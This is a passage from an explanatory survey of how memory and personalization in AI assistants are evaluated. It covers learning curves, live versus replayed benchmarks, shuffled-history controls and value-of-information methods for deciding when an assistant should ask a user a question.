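| Qwen3 235B | 2.87 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest early rise but only the fourth-best average. Overall, GPT-5's slope was practically zero and the other four models' slopes were negative. Rahman and colleagues attribute the early rise partly to the simplicity of the first sessions. They made the later sessions harder, with references to earlier conversations, more noise and more emotional questions, so the negative slopes don't show that the models came to know their users less well. Without a no-memory condition, we can't separate learning from difficulty in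 these slopes.

LikeBench also tested recall by having each model list facts about the user after the last session. Qwen3 produced 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 only 17 with 86% accuracy, yet DeepSeek R1's likability score was 28% higher. GPT-5 did well on both recall and likability. Five models are too few to estimate how closely the two are related, but the comparison shows that better recall doesn't guarantee replies the user likes better.

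### Plateaus and cumulative loss

Learning curves usually flatten, and the level at which they flatten matters. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 people at home for 14 days. Every two and a half minutes, an assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B decided whether to suggest something. The simulated user scored each decision out of 4, with one point each for content, frequency, timing, and tone and safety. At the end of each day, the assistant trained on its user's ratings. Its average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 and then stabilized, while assistants that only had the earlier events or ratings in their prompts hardly improved.

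The average hides large differences between users. On day 14, scores ranged from 2.53 to 3.82. The user with the lowest score wanted analytical material early in the morning and reflective material late in the evening, which the assistant never learned to provide reliably. For that user, a plateau meant that the assistant had stopped improving while it still had a lot to learn.

Some of the rise may also have little to do with learning about individual users. The assistant cut its suggestions from about 24 an hour to about 6, which almost anyone would welcome, and its score for matching personal preferences rose less than its other scores. Giving the assistant another person's history is one way to check for such general gains.

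Like a final score, a slope can't show when the plateau began. Suppose two assistants follow these percentages of a user's preferences over five sessions:

| Assistant | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Slope | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 6 | 180 |
| Slow learner | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 6 | 270 |

The two learners have the same first score, last score, slope and R² (0.5), but the slow learner gave its user three more bad sessions than the other did. Cumulative loss, the sum of each session's shortfall from 100, reflects this difference.

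*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this measure for agents that fetch household objects or choose products for simulated users. The loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, and it is averaged up to each point in the run. The paper compares an agent that learns only from corrections after a mistake with one that can also ask before acting. After the users' preferences changed, the two agents' success curves nearly overlapped. In the household tasks, their success rates in a final test without feedback were 68.3% and 68.8%. The agent that could ask still had the lower cumulative error.

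The loss that Liang and colleagues use counts only wrong actions, so an agent that asked before every step could have a very low total loss and still be exhausting to use. They separately report how often each agent needed feedback.

A related measure, regret, is the assistant's loss minus the loss that an assistant with full knowledge of the user's preferences would have had on the same tasks. Cumulative regret grows in a straight line if the assistant makes avoidable mistakes at a constant rate and flattens if it learns, though it can climb again each time the user's preferences change. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests how personal agents choose among skills for their users. Two of its language-model agents had the user's past statistics in their prompts, but their regret grew in a nearly straight line, so they apparently got little better at using that information.

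Unlike the slope, cumulative loss reflects how well an assistant performs but not whether it improves. The assistant that scores 80 three times has a total loss of 60, against 117 for the one that scores 60, 61 and 62, even though it learned nothing. An evaluator can isolate the contribution of memory by subtracting the loss of the same assistant without memory over the same sessions. In MultiSessionCollab, each user made about one fewer correction per session when Llama-3.3-70B kept notes, or roughly 20 fewer over the whole run.

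## Does it matter whether the assistant produced the history it is tested on?

The learning curves above come from assistants that held their own sessions. Researchers call such tests on-policy because the history results from the tested assistant's own replies and questions (its "policy"). They call tests that use a fixed history off-policy.

Who produced the history could matter because an assistant's behaviour affects what the user tells it. An assistant given a fixed history can't ask its own questions, but it may get evidence that its own behaviour would never have produced. Suppose a concise assistant answers Nora's first request in two sentences, and she thanks it and moves on. The assistant has served her well but has little evidence about what she likes. If an evaluator instead gives it the session in which Nora got six paragraphs and complained, it can pass a question about answer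 length by remembering a complaint it would never have provoked.

An assistant's own words also go into its memory, so a talkative assistant leaves itself more text to search and summarize.

### Replaying another assistant's conversations

*AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replaying changes the results. The benchmark has 20 simulated users, each with a set of personal facts, such as where they work or how many guests come to their bridge evenings. Some of these facts change over ten periods. GPT-4.1 plays the user and opens each conversation with a pre-written message that implies one or more of the facts. For example, someone who asks how to stay productive without a commute probably works from home. GPT-4.1 then responds to whatever the assistant writes. The conversations with one user averaged between 60,000 and 140,000 tokens, depending on the model tested.

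At the start and after each period, the assistant answers ten multiple-choice questions per user. Each correct answer depends on two or three of the facts. Cheng and colleagues convert accuracy into a memory score:

memory score = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy when told the facts − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 0.29 means the assistant got 29% of the way from guessing to the result it achieves when it knows every relevant fact.

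They tested each assistant twice, once on its own conversations and once on a replay of GPT-4.1's. These are the scores for eight of the ten memory set-ups, all with GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers. The rank among the ten is in brackets:

| Memory set-up | Own conversations | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts: 30 retrieved, 4 recent messages kept | 0.291 (1) | 0.253 (4) |
| Extracted facts: 30 retrieved, 8 recent messages kept | 0.278 (2) | 0.271 (2) |
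| Extracted facts: 10 retrieved, 4 recent messages kept | 0.275 (3) | 0.273 (1) |
| Extracted facts: 30 retrieved, no recent messages kept | 0.261 (5) | 0.262 (3) |
| Extracted facts: 50 retrieved, 4 recent messages kept | 0.251 (6) | 0.248 (5) |
| Search over raw conversation | 0.227 (8) | 0.241 (6) |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 0.203 (9) | 0.198 (10) |
| Notes in the prompt | 0.172 (10) | 0.199 (9) |

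A developer who relied on replayed conversations would choose the wrong settings. In replay, retrieving 10 facts looked better than retrieving 30, and keeping four recent messages looked worse than keeping eight or none. In live conversations, retrieving 30 facts and keeping four messages did best.

The difference between two assistants, a and b, in live conversations can be split into two parts:

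own(a) − own(b) = [replay(a) − replay(b)] + [(own(a) − replay(a)) − (own(b) − replay(b))]

A fixed-history test measures only the first bracket. The second is how much more *a* gains than *b* from being tested on its own conversations. When *a* retrieves 30 facts and *b* retrieves 10, both with four recent messages, the first bracket is −0.020 and the second is 0.038 − 0.002 = 0.036. The live difference is therefore +0.016, so the fixed-history test gets the sign wrong.

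Most of the shifts are small, though. They averaged 0.014 across the ten set-ups, and only three exceeded 0.02. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the live test five times with four models that used no separate memory system, the scores had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010, so many of the smaller shifts could be due to chance. The live and replayed rankings also agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical order). A replay seems good enough to separate strong memory systems from weak ones, but not to tune a system or choose between systems with similar scores.

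Replaying mattered less for models that kept the whole conversation in their prompts than for memory systems. Six of the eight models kept their rank. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from 0.269 to 0.204 and from third place to fifth. GPT-4.1 scored 0.244 both times because the replayed conversations were its own. Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory systems are more sensitive because what they store is closely tied to how they converse, but didn't test this. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025.

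The comparison probably understates the effect for an assistant that asks good questions. The simulated user has instructions not to reveal any of the tested facts after the opening message, even when the assistant asks. The live and replayed conversations therefore contain essentially the same information about those facts and differ mainly in length, wording and topic.

### Different conversations, same facts

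*EvalMem* (2026) introduces DynaMem-Bench, in which facts can come up at any point in a live conversation, but every system receives the same facts by the end of the session.

A plan written in advance lists each session's new and changed facts. Every system gets the same opening message. GPT-4o then plays the user, responding to the system's replies and working the listed facts into the conversation, while a tracker crosses them off. If any are left at turn 19, the user states all the remaining ones in one message. This happened in 11.6% of sessions on average, ranging from 4.1% for users with a concise style to 21.4% for those with an indirect one. A final check confirms that every listed fact came up. Read-only probes then test the system's memory.

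The benchmark has ten users with ten sessions each and 962 questions, 172 of which the system should decline to answer because it has no valid evidence. In session 6, a central fact about the user changes, such as the city where they live. In session 7, a fact that depends on it changes too, such as their commute. For 30% of the users, the central fact returns to its old value in session 9.

Seven memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini answered 60.8% of the questions correctly on average, ranging from 49.6% for GAM to 71.2% for TiMem. The same systems averaged 68.1% on LoCoMo, a widely used fixed-history benchmark. The questions also differ between the two tests, so the 7.3-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of live conversation. Changing facts seem to account for part of the drop. Accuracy on these facts averaged 63.0% before they changed and 51.5% afterward. Questions about facts that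 changed back were the hardest, with 47.3% answered correctly.

Guaranteeing that the user reveals the facts makes the comparison of memories fairer, but it also removes most of the reward for asking about them. An assistant that draws out a fact with a good question in turn 3 ends the session with no more information than one that waits for the user to mention it in turn 19.

### Did the assistant fail to store, find or use the fact?

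To find out why an answer was wrong, Cheng and colleagues also ask the assistant for the current value of each fact at every test point. If it reports all the relevant facts correctly but still picks the wrong answer, they count a failure to use the memory. If it gets one of them wrong, they check its answer for that fact at the test point closest to when the fact came up. They count a writing failure if that earlier answer was also wrong, and a reading failure if it was right. For GPT-4.1-mini with notes in its prompt, writing failures affected 29.3% of answers, reading failures 24.2% and failures of use 11.8%.

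These labels depend on what the assistant can report, which isn't always what its memory contains. A system that stores every message word for word can still be labeled a "writing" failure if its search misses the message the first time.

*EvalMem* avoids this problem by inspecting the stored memory. It checks separately whether the fact is in the store, what the system's own search returned, and whether the model can answer when given the right evidence. The evaluator's search has to be very thorough, or facts that are merely hard to find will be counted as storage failures. An ordinary search missed 29.8% of the facts known to be present, while the final version, which also uses the correct evidence as a search term, missed 4.4%.

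In DynaMem-Bench, retrieval failures were the most common, affecting 25.9% of questions, compared with 9.7% for storage failures and 5.0% for answering failures. A question could have more than one type of failure. The pattern was similar on LoCoMo, which uses fixed conversations, at 22.1%, 7.7% and 6.5%. A fixed history was therefore enough to identify retrieval as the weakest step.

### Four months with a personal agent

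AMemGym and DynaMem-Bench mostly test facts about the user. MemPABench (October 2026) tests how the user wants the assistant to behave, which the user shows mainly by reacting to the assistant's actions. Li and colleagues gave each of their four simulated users 99 sessions, spread over four months of the user's work and personal life. Of these, 94 are live and five replay a scripted event in which the user changes one preference.

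The assistant has 83 tools for tasks involving e-mail, calendars, bills and the like, and the effects of its actions carry over into later sessions. Each session leads to a decision about one cell in the user's table of 28 preferences, such as whether to send a message without asking first. The assistant has to declare its choice by calling a special tool, so the evaluator can compare the choice with the true preference without a judge. The 23 cells that stay the same each come up in three live sessions, while the five that change each come up three times before the change and twice after it.

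The simulated user always reacts to the assistant's decision. One user wants the assistant to handle routine matters alone but to check before contacting other people. When an assistant texted the user's acquaintance Carla without asking, the user replied that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." If the assistant had asked, the user would have approved that one text. Both reactions are evidence of the preference, but the complaint is much more explicit, so the assistant that made the mistake may have learned more than one that asked.

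The live test uses a fixed history for its change events. In one, the assistant handles three errands in a single reply, a cheap flight goes unbooked, and the user asks it to take one item at a time from then on. Every assistant gets this transcript word for word, as if it had taken part, so they all have the same evidence of the change.

After the last session, probes test all 28 cells. The results below are averages over GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

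| Memory | Correct selections | Correct in both contexts | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After four months with the user, the three systems that search their memory did about as well as an assistant with no memory of the user. The system that keeps a notes file scored 9.6 points higher than that baseline, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 15.6.

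The last two columns of the table are deliberately strict. The "both contexts" column covers the 18 cases in which a user wants different things at work and in personal life, and the assistant has to get both right. The last column covers the 20 changed cells. An assistant that always picks the same setting scores zero in both columns, so the 21.8% score without memory shows that the models' defaults vary somewhat with the task. A low score in the last column can mean either that the assistant never learned the old preference or that it missed the change.

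Preferences about what the assistant does, such as whether it asks before acting, were harder to get right than preferences about how its replies read. Without memory, assistants got 40.3% of the first kind right and 56.6% of the second. With the notes file, they got 54.3% and 62.9%.

### Stored, but not found or not kept in context

Li and colleagues examined a sample of the prompts that the assistants received just before choosing a setting. A preference that applied to the decision appeared in 7 of 334 prompts with the three search-based systems and in 60 of 111 with the notes file.

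In one case, a user had objected at work to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All four memories contained the objection. The assistant with the notes file saw it and made the right choice. The search over raw messages returned the reminder but not the objection, while Mem0 and MemOS returned only details of earlier tasks. The assistants using these three memories chose to contact the user unprompted again.

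A likely reason is that these systems use the user's latest message as the search query. A request about a meeting resembles earlier messages about meetings much more than it resembles a complaint about reminders. The notes file avoids the problem because the assistant reads all of it. The evidence that Mem0 and MemOS had stored the preferences comes from only two probes, whereas the search over raw messages keeps everything by design.

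Reading everything causes a different problem, which is that assistants carry preferences from one context into another. In cases where a user's two contexts differ, assistants with the notes file chose one context's preference for both 26.9% of the time, against 6.0% without memory. This excludes cases where the shared choice was the model's default. One user wanted tasks handled one at a time in personal life but grouped at work. The notes listed the personal rule under a general heading, and three of the four models then applied it at work in every repeat. Nora's assistant made the same mistake when it applied "short answers" to her sourdough question. The notes file's lower score in the "both contexts" column may be due to chance, since the interval for the difference includes zero (−17.1 to +1.4 points). The rise in carried-over preferences is clearer, at 20.8 points with an interval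 of 10.2 to 31.9.

Among the cells that differ by context or change over time, most wrong choices matched the model's default, the setting it chose without memory. Li and colleagues conclude that memory has to overcome strong habits. But 10 of the 14 attributes have only two settings, so when the default is wrong for one of these, any error has to match it. Assistants that had been told the preference provide a better test of habit. They chose wrongly in only 8 of 1,344 probes, each time picking the default. This suggests that models choosing a setting rarely follow their habits over a clearly stated preference. The larger problem is that the preference seldom reaches the prompt.

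The best kind of memory differs between the live benchmarks. Notes in the prompt came last in AMemGym, while a notes file came first in MemPABench. MemOS led the memory systems in PERMA's fixed-history test but made no difference in MemPABench. The benchmarks differ in the models, how the notes are written and what the assistant has to remember, so the live format alone can't explain the reversals.

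### What live testing costs

A live session in MemPABench takes about 10 to 20 minutes. One user's sessions must run in order, because each starts from the memory and records left by the previous one, so one user's 94 live sessions take between 16 and 31 hours. Testing four models with four memory systems on four users requires 64 such runs, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours in total, although separate runs can happen in parallel. Simulating the user adds little to the cost. In AMemGym, using GPT-4.1 as the simulated user cost $0.17 per user profile, compared with about $13 for using it as the tested assistant.

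Slow tests tend to have few users, so their results depend heavily on who those users are. In MemPABench, the notes file raised correct selections, averaged over the four models, by 19.6 points for one user, 9.5 for another, and 4.8 and 4.5 for the remaining two. About half of the total gain came from a single user. Li and colleagues calculated the interval of 3.9 to 15.6 points by resampling the probes of these same four users, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about how much the notes would help other users.

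Live tests also make it harder to say why one assistant did better than another. It may have a better memory, it may have prompted more informative reactions, or its conversations may have gone well by chance. Repeating the probes doesn't settle this. The three repeats in MemPABench all start from the same frozen memory, so they can't show how different the notes would have been after another run of the same four months. Cheng and colleagues repeated their whole test, which is much shorter.

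All three benchmarks limit the problem by fixing part of the history:

| Benchmark | Same for every assistant | Depends on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AMemGym | Opening messages, which contain the tested facts | The rest of each conversation |
| DynaMem-Bench | Opening messages and the facts heard by the end of each session | When and how the facts come up |
| MemPABench | The preference each session tests and the five change events | The assistant's actions, their effects and the user's reactions |

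These controls make the scores easier to compare, but they protect assistants from the consequences of their own behaviour. In MemPABench, every preference comes up in at least three live sessions, whatever the assistant does. In real use, if an assistant once sent a message too early, Nora might stop delegating messages to it, and it would then get few further chances to learn what she wants.

An evaluator can keep the test more realistic by letting the sessions run freely, saving each assistant's history, and replaying it to the other assistants. The replays don't need a simulated user, and they let the evaluator compare scores on own and replayed histories, as shown above. Li and colleagues didn't do this, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference between memory systems came from the conversations each one had.

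## Does the gain come from knowing this user?

An assistant can improve over many sessions without learning anything specific to its user. It may learn what kinds of task come up, how the simulated user reacts, or what most people like. Suppose Nora's assistant notes that summaries work better when they start with the conclusion. Its scores with Nora rise, but the same note would have helped with almost anyone.

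The no-memory condition can't separate the two kinds of learning, because it removes both. In a shuffled-history control, the evaluator gives the assistant another person's history of the same size and leaves the test tasks unchanged. Any gain that remains doesn't depend on having this user's history.

### Vague requests to a coding assistant

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this control on coding assistants in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*. Their benchmark, CAPA, is based on the assumption that people are vague in characteristic ways. For example, there are two standard methods to "normalize" some data, and a programmer may always mean the same one, so an assistant that remembers earlier sessions needn't ask again.

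The tasks come from HumanEval, a public set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Xu and colleagues wrote ten user profiles, such as a senior architect and a panicking first-year student, and six habits of leaving information out. One habit is replacing programming terms with jargon from another field, and another is assuming the assistant can see the user's files. Each of CAPA's 60 cells combines one profile with two habits and contains ten sessions, for 600 in total. In each cell, five resolved sessions serve as the history and the other five as tests.

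In a test session, the assistant gets a vague request and has eight turns in which to ask questions or submit code. A judge combines hidden test results with a comparison to a reference solution. The vagueness is the main obstacle. When given the original problem descriptions, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them eventually.

These are the results for all 12 models, without history and with the user's own:

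| Model | First-turn success | Eventual success | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% → 31.0% | 74.3% → 84.3% | 4.42 → 2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7% → 18.3% | 79.0% → 78.7% | 4.28 → 3.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% → 60.3% | 88.0% → 90.0% | 2.80 → 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.3% → 14.0% | 76.0% → 83.7% | 3.97 → 3.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.0% → 38.7% | 79.3% → 81.7% | 3.66 → 2.93 |
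| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% → 17.7% | 76.3% → 79.0% | 4.09 → 3.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.3% → 32.3% | 77.0% → 82.0% | 3.71 → 3.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% → 46.7% | 85.3% → 89.7% | 3.22 → 2.46 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 17.7% → 29.7% | 77.7% → 82.7% | 3.93 → 3.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.7% → 16.0% | 10.0% → 30.0% | 7.45 → 6.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% → 23.0% | 23.3% → 27.7% | 6.44 → 6.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.7% → 21.3% | 56.0% → 74.3% | 5.34 → 3.99 |

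On average, history raised first-turn success by 15.6 percentage points and eventual success by 6.8 points. It also saved 0.81 turns, counting each unsolved session as eight turns. The larger effect on the first turn makes sense, because an assistant without history can still get the missing information by asking. The results date from July 2026, and several of these companies have released newer models since.

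### Most of GPT-5.5's gain was generic

Xu and colleagues then gave three of the models five resolved sessions from other users. First-turn success changed as follows:

| Model | No history | Other users' histories | Own history | Generic share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.33% | 29.00% | 31.00% | 93% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.67% | 34.67% | 46.67% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.33% | 15.67% | 17.67% | 14% |

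The last column follows from the other three:

generic share = (score with other users' histories − score with none) / (score with own history − score with none)

For GPT-5.5, this ratio is 26.67 / 28.67, or 93%. Without history, the model almost never succeeded immediately, perhaps because it usually asked a question first. Seeing five solved sessions from any user may have made it more likely to submit code immediately. Its eventual success rate was slightly higher with other users' histories (85.0%) than with the user's own (84.3%).

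The share can mislead when the total gain is small. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to have learned mostly about the user, but it gained only seven sessions out of 300, one of which it also gained with other users' histories. For both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the user's own history added 2 points more than other users' histories did. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is 3 to 4 points, so neither result is clearly above zero. GLM-5.2's difference was 12 points, or about three standard errors.

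The paper's results for GLM-5.2 are inconsistent, though. The paper also breaks down the results with the user's own history by task difficulty. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the breakdown adds up to the own-history scores above. For GLM-5.2, it adds up to 34.67%, exactly the score with other users' histories, and the figures for eventual success and turns also match those with other users' histories. The breakdown most likely used the wrong run, since the paper gives 46.67% for own history everywhere else. But the discrepancy needs to be resolved because GLM-5.2 provides the best evidence of personal learning in CAPA.

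Xu and colleagues also had a second model check the history for a recurring pattern and point the assistant to the most useful past session. This raised GPT-5.5's first-turn success from 31.0% to 44.3%. They compared this method with the user's own unfiltered history but not with shuffled history, so the extra 13 points could also come from something other than knowing this user.

### How alike are CAPA's users?

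If two users want the same things, swapping their histories changes little, however well the assistant knows them. CAPA's users often share habits. Each habit appears in 20 of the 60 cells, so a session picked at random from another cell has a 59% chance of showing at least one of the test user's two habits. Five such sessions from different cells would almost always include at least one that does.

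CAPA also checks the code against the same HumanEval tests for every user. In the "normalize" example, two people could make the same request and want different code, but in CAPA a user's profile and habits affect how they describe a task, not which solution is correct. An assistant that learns to guess the standard textbook function will therefore do well with all of CAPA's users.

This probably makes the generic share larger than it would be for preferences people disagree on, such as whether an assistant may send a message without asking. Also, the 600 sessions were drawn from 164 problems, so some problems must repeat. Another user's history, unlike the user's own, could therefore contain the solution to the test problem. If the repeats are evenly spread and nobody filtered them out, this would happen in about 3% of tests, far too few to explain GPT-5.5's result.

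### What the control adds to a learning curve

The difference Δ(i) between an assistant with memory and one without at session i has two parts:

Δ(i) = [own(i) − shuffled(i)] + [shuffled(i) − none(i)]

Here shuffled(i) is the assistant's score when it has notes from the same number of sessions with a different user. If only the second bracket grows, the assistant is getting better at the task in general but not at serving this user.

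A curve that only compares having memory with having none combines the gain from knowing this user with the gain from notes that would help with any user. In MultiSessionCollab, for instance, only the user can see the problem, so a note reminding the assistant to ask for the full problem first would help with every user and still count towards Δ(i). Mehri and colleagues also drew each user's three preferences at random from a shared list, so one user's notes will sometimes suit another. The generic shares in CAPA vary too widely between models to give a standard correction for such curves. Until someone runs the control, these curves are stronger evidence that memory helps than that the assistant knows its user.

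The control, which uses another user's history, is most informative where the two users' preferences differ. Suppose Nora and her colleague Omar both want short answers at work, but only Nora wants to approve messages before they go out. An assistant that has learned only from Omar's history will still give Nora answers of the right length, so only the question about messages can show whose history it is using.

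The same confusion can affect training. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for the best instruction for turning a user's history into a short profile. Pairing users with other people's histories changed the score that guided the search by only 3.3 points on a categorization task (p = 0.555). Searching with such a score does little to favour instructions that capture individual users, and the resulting instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from. However, the score came from only 30 users, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.0 to +11.7 points, so the comparison could have missed a real effect.

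### When another person's history does harm

In other tests, the whole gain disappears when a stranger's history replaces the user's. *APeB* includes a check on 500 real shopping sessions, in which a model has to pick out the product a person bought from the others they looked at. GPT-5.2 was right 70.8% of the time with only the search query, 68.1% with a stranger's history of the same length, and 83.1% with the shopper's own. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern.

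A stranger's history also covers different topics, so this is weaker evidence of personal knowledge than it looks. Someone shopping for face cream may have watched videos about face cream the week before, and a random stranger probably hasn't.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters. Their model, a frozen Qwen2.5-3B with a small trained add-on, assigned news articles to 15 categories using six earlier articles from the user's history:

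| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, same model | 74.5% |
| None, model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but the user's own history raised it by only 2.3 points over a model that had learned to work without one. Most of the 10.1-point drop therefore came from the harm done by a misleading history. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with just their category labels, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points, so topic accounts for most of the gap. For users the model hadn't seen in training, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, and the interval included zero.

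The task is old and the model is small, but the lesson applies to other tests. A stranger's history should match the user's in topic as well as length, and the evaluator should also report the score with no history. Romanova and colleagues found the reverse problem in a small test on tagging films. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none, so comparing the user's history only with no history would have made a generic gain look personal.

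A similar user's profile isn't always the best substitute for the user's own. *PRIME* (2025) predicts which replies in an online debate forum a given person will find persuasive. Every swap of that person's profile for someone else's lowered its scores, and the most similar users' profiles lowered them most. The paper's explanation is that people with similar posting histories can still be persuaded by different replies, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences. With a very different person's profile, the model seems to fall back on general knowledge. Swapping in a similar user's profile therefore tests whether the assistant has learned what sets this user apart, while the result of a random swap also reflects differences in topic.

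### Guessing without any history

An assistant may also do well because it can guess what a user wants from their job, their way of writing or a resemblance to someone famous. This is a particular risk in MemPABench, where the simulated users are modelled on television characters. Li and colleagues asked the four tested models to predict each user's 28 settings from different amounts of information:

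| Information given | Settings guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| The character's name, show and original profile | 53.2% |
| The anonymized profile | 46.4% |
| Nothing about the user | 46.2% |
| (Random choice) | 45.2% |

Changing the names and places removed nearly all of the advantage. The 6.8 points in question are considerable, given that the best memory system in the main test gained only 9.6. The profiles in this check covered occupation, living arrangements and relationships, but not personality or manner of speaking. In the live sessions, the simulated users keep their characters' way of talking, apart from catchphrases, so an assistant could still pick up clues from their speech, which this check doesn't cover.

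The models could infer almost nothing about these four users from their jobs and families. That may not hold in benchmarks where a language model invents both the person and the preferences. If it gives a busy executive a preference for short answers, another model can easily guess that preference. Asking the tested model to predict the preferences from the profile alone is a simple way to check.

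Open questions leave less room for guessing. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested four models without any user history on 1,000 questions such as "What multi-course dining style do I enjoy?", and all four scored below 3%. So almost all correct answers on that test have to come from memory.

Finally, having a memory might change how a model behaves, whatever the memory contains. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which studied how memories affect which news outlets models cite, tested this by adding a placebo memory about houseplants. Across six models, the placebo produced no detectable change in any of five measures. Two models did shift towards right-leaning outlets (p = 0.018 and 0.022), but with six models and five measures, one or two such results are likely by chance.

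## What is a question worth over many sessions?

An assistant that doesn't know a user's preference can guess it, wait for the user to reveal it, or ask. Asking is often quickest, but every question interrupts the user, and some answers don't change what the assistant does. Decision theorists worked out how to weigh these benefits and drawbacks long before chatbots existed, though mostly for a single decision.

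### A single decision

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) defines the value of information as the expected result with the information minus the expected result without it. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid has an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid in advance would double that to 54/96, while knowing the company's own costs would raise it only to 28/96.

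Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own costs, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. The company can use the rival bid to decide whether it wins the contract, but it can use its costs only to decide which contracts to avoid. These values assume perfect information, so they are upper limits, and no study of the company's costs alone is worth more than 1/96.

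Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to agents built on language models. For a question q with possible answers y, they calculate

net value(q) = Σ p(y) · V(y) − V(now) − c

where p(y) is the probability of each answer, V(y) is the expected utility of the best action after that answer, V(now) is the expected utility of the best action without asking, and c is the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking once no question has a net value above zero.

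Suppose Nora's assistant is booking a flight to a supplier and thinks there is a 75% chance that she wants an aisle seat. A booking is worth 1 with the right seat and 0.8 with the wrong one. If the assistant books an aisle seat without asking, the expected utility is 0.95. If it asks first, it gets the seat right and the utility is 1, so the answer is worth 0.05. If interrupting Nora costs 0.15, the assistant shouldn't ask. (Had it been 95% sure, it would have valued the answer at only 0.01, even if its belief was wrong.)

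In Dong and colleagues' method, the language model estimates the probabilities and simulates how the user would answer. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

### Several questions before one decision

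Valuing questions one at a time can go wrong even when there is only one decision to make. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) instead treats questioning as a sequence of choices. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when the true state, here what the user wants, is hidden. At each step, the system either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or makes the final decision, which ends the process.

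Boutilier illustrates the problem with a user who likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the system doesn't know which two. It has six risky options, each of which leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a safe option worth about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system asks about outcome 6 and learns that the user likes it, the other liked outcome could still be 5 or 1. The best risky option is then worth about 0.725, so the safe option is still better. One more question would identify the pair and raise the value to about 0.95. But because no single answer changes the decision, a system that looks only one question ahead won't ask any questions.

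In the model, the user's preferences never change. Boutilier says that extending it to a set of possible decision situations is straightforward, but that long-term interaction with changing preferences is an open challenge.

### One question before many tasks

An assistant that serves Nora for months faces the reverse situation, in which one answer can improve many later decisions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, define the Prospective Personalization Value (PPV) of a missing preference m as

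PPV(m) = E[Σ ΔU(k; m)] − C(m)

The sum runs over future tasks k, up to some horizon. ΔU(k; m) is the utility of task k if the assistant knows m, minus its utility if it doesn't, and E is the average over the tasks that might come up. C(m) is the burden on the user, which combines the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing something personal. The user bears this burden once but benefits whenever the preference matters.

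Wang and colleagues also use a seat preference as their example, with the same numbers as for Nora above. Asking subtracts 0.15 and each use of the answer adds 0.05, so the question has a net value of -0.10 if the answer is used for only one booking. Over four bookings the answer adds 0.20, and the PPV is 0.05. They call such preferences amortization-dependent, meaning that only the total gain over later tasks justifies the question.

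They also prove that a rule that considers only the current task never acquires a preference if the gain from knowing it is below the cost of asking at every task. On Nora's first flight, the gain is less than the cost, so the assistant guesses. It makes the same comparison on every later flight and guesses each time. PPV adds the gains together, so it turns positive once the expected number of uses exceeds the cost divided by the gain per use, which here is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

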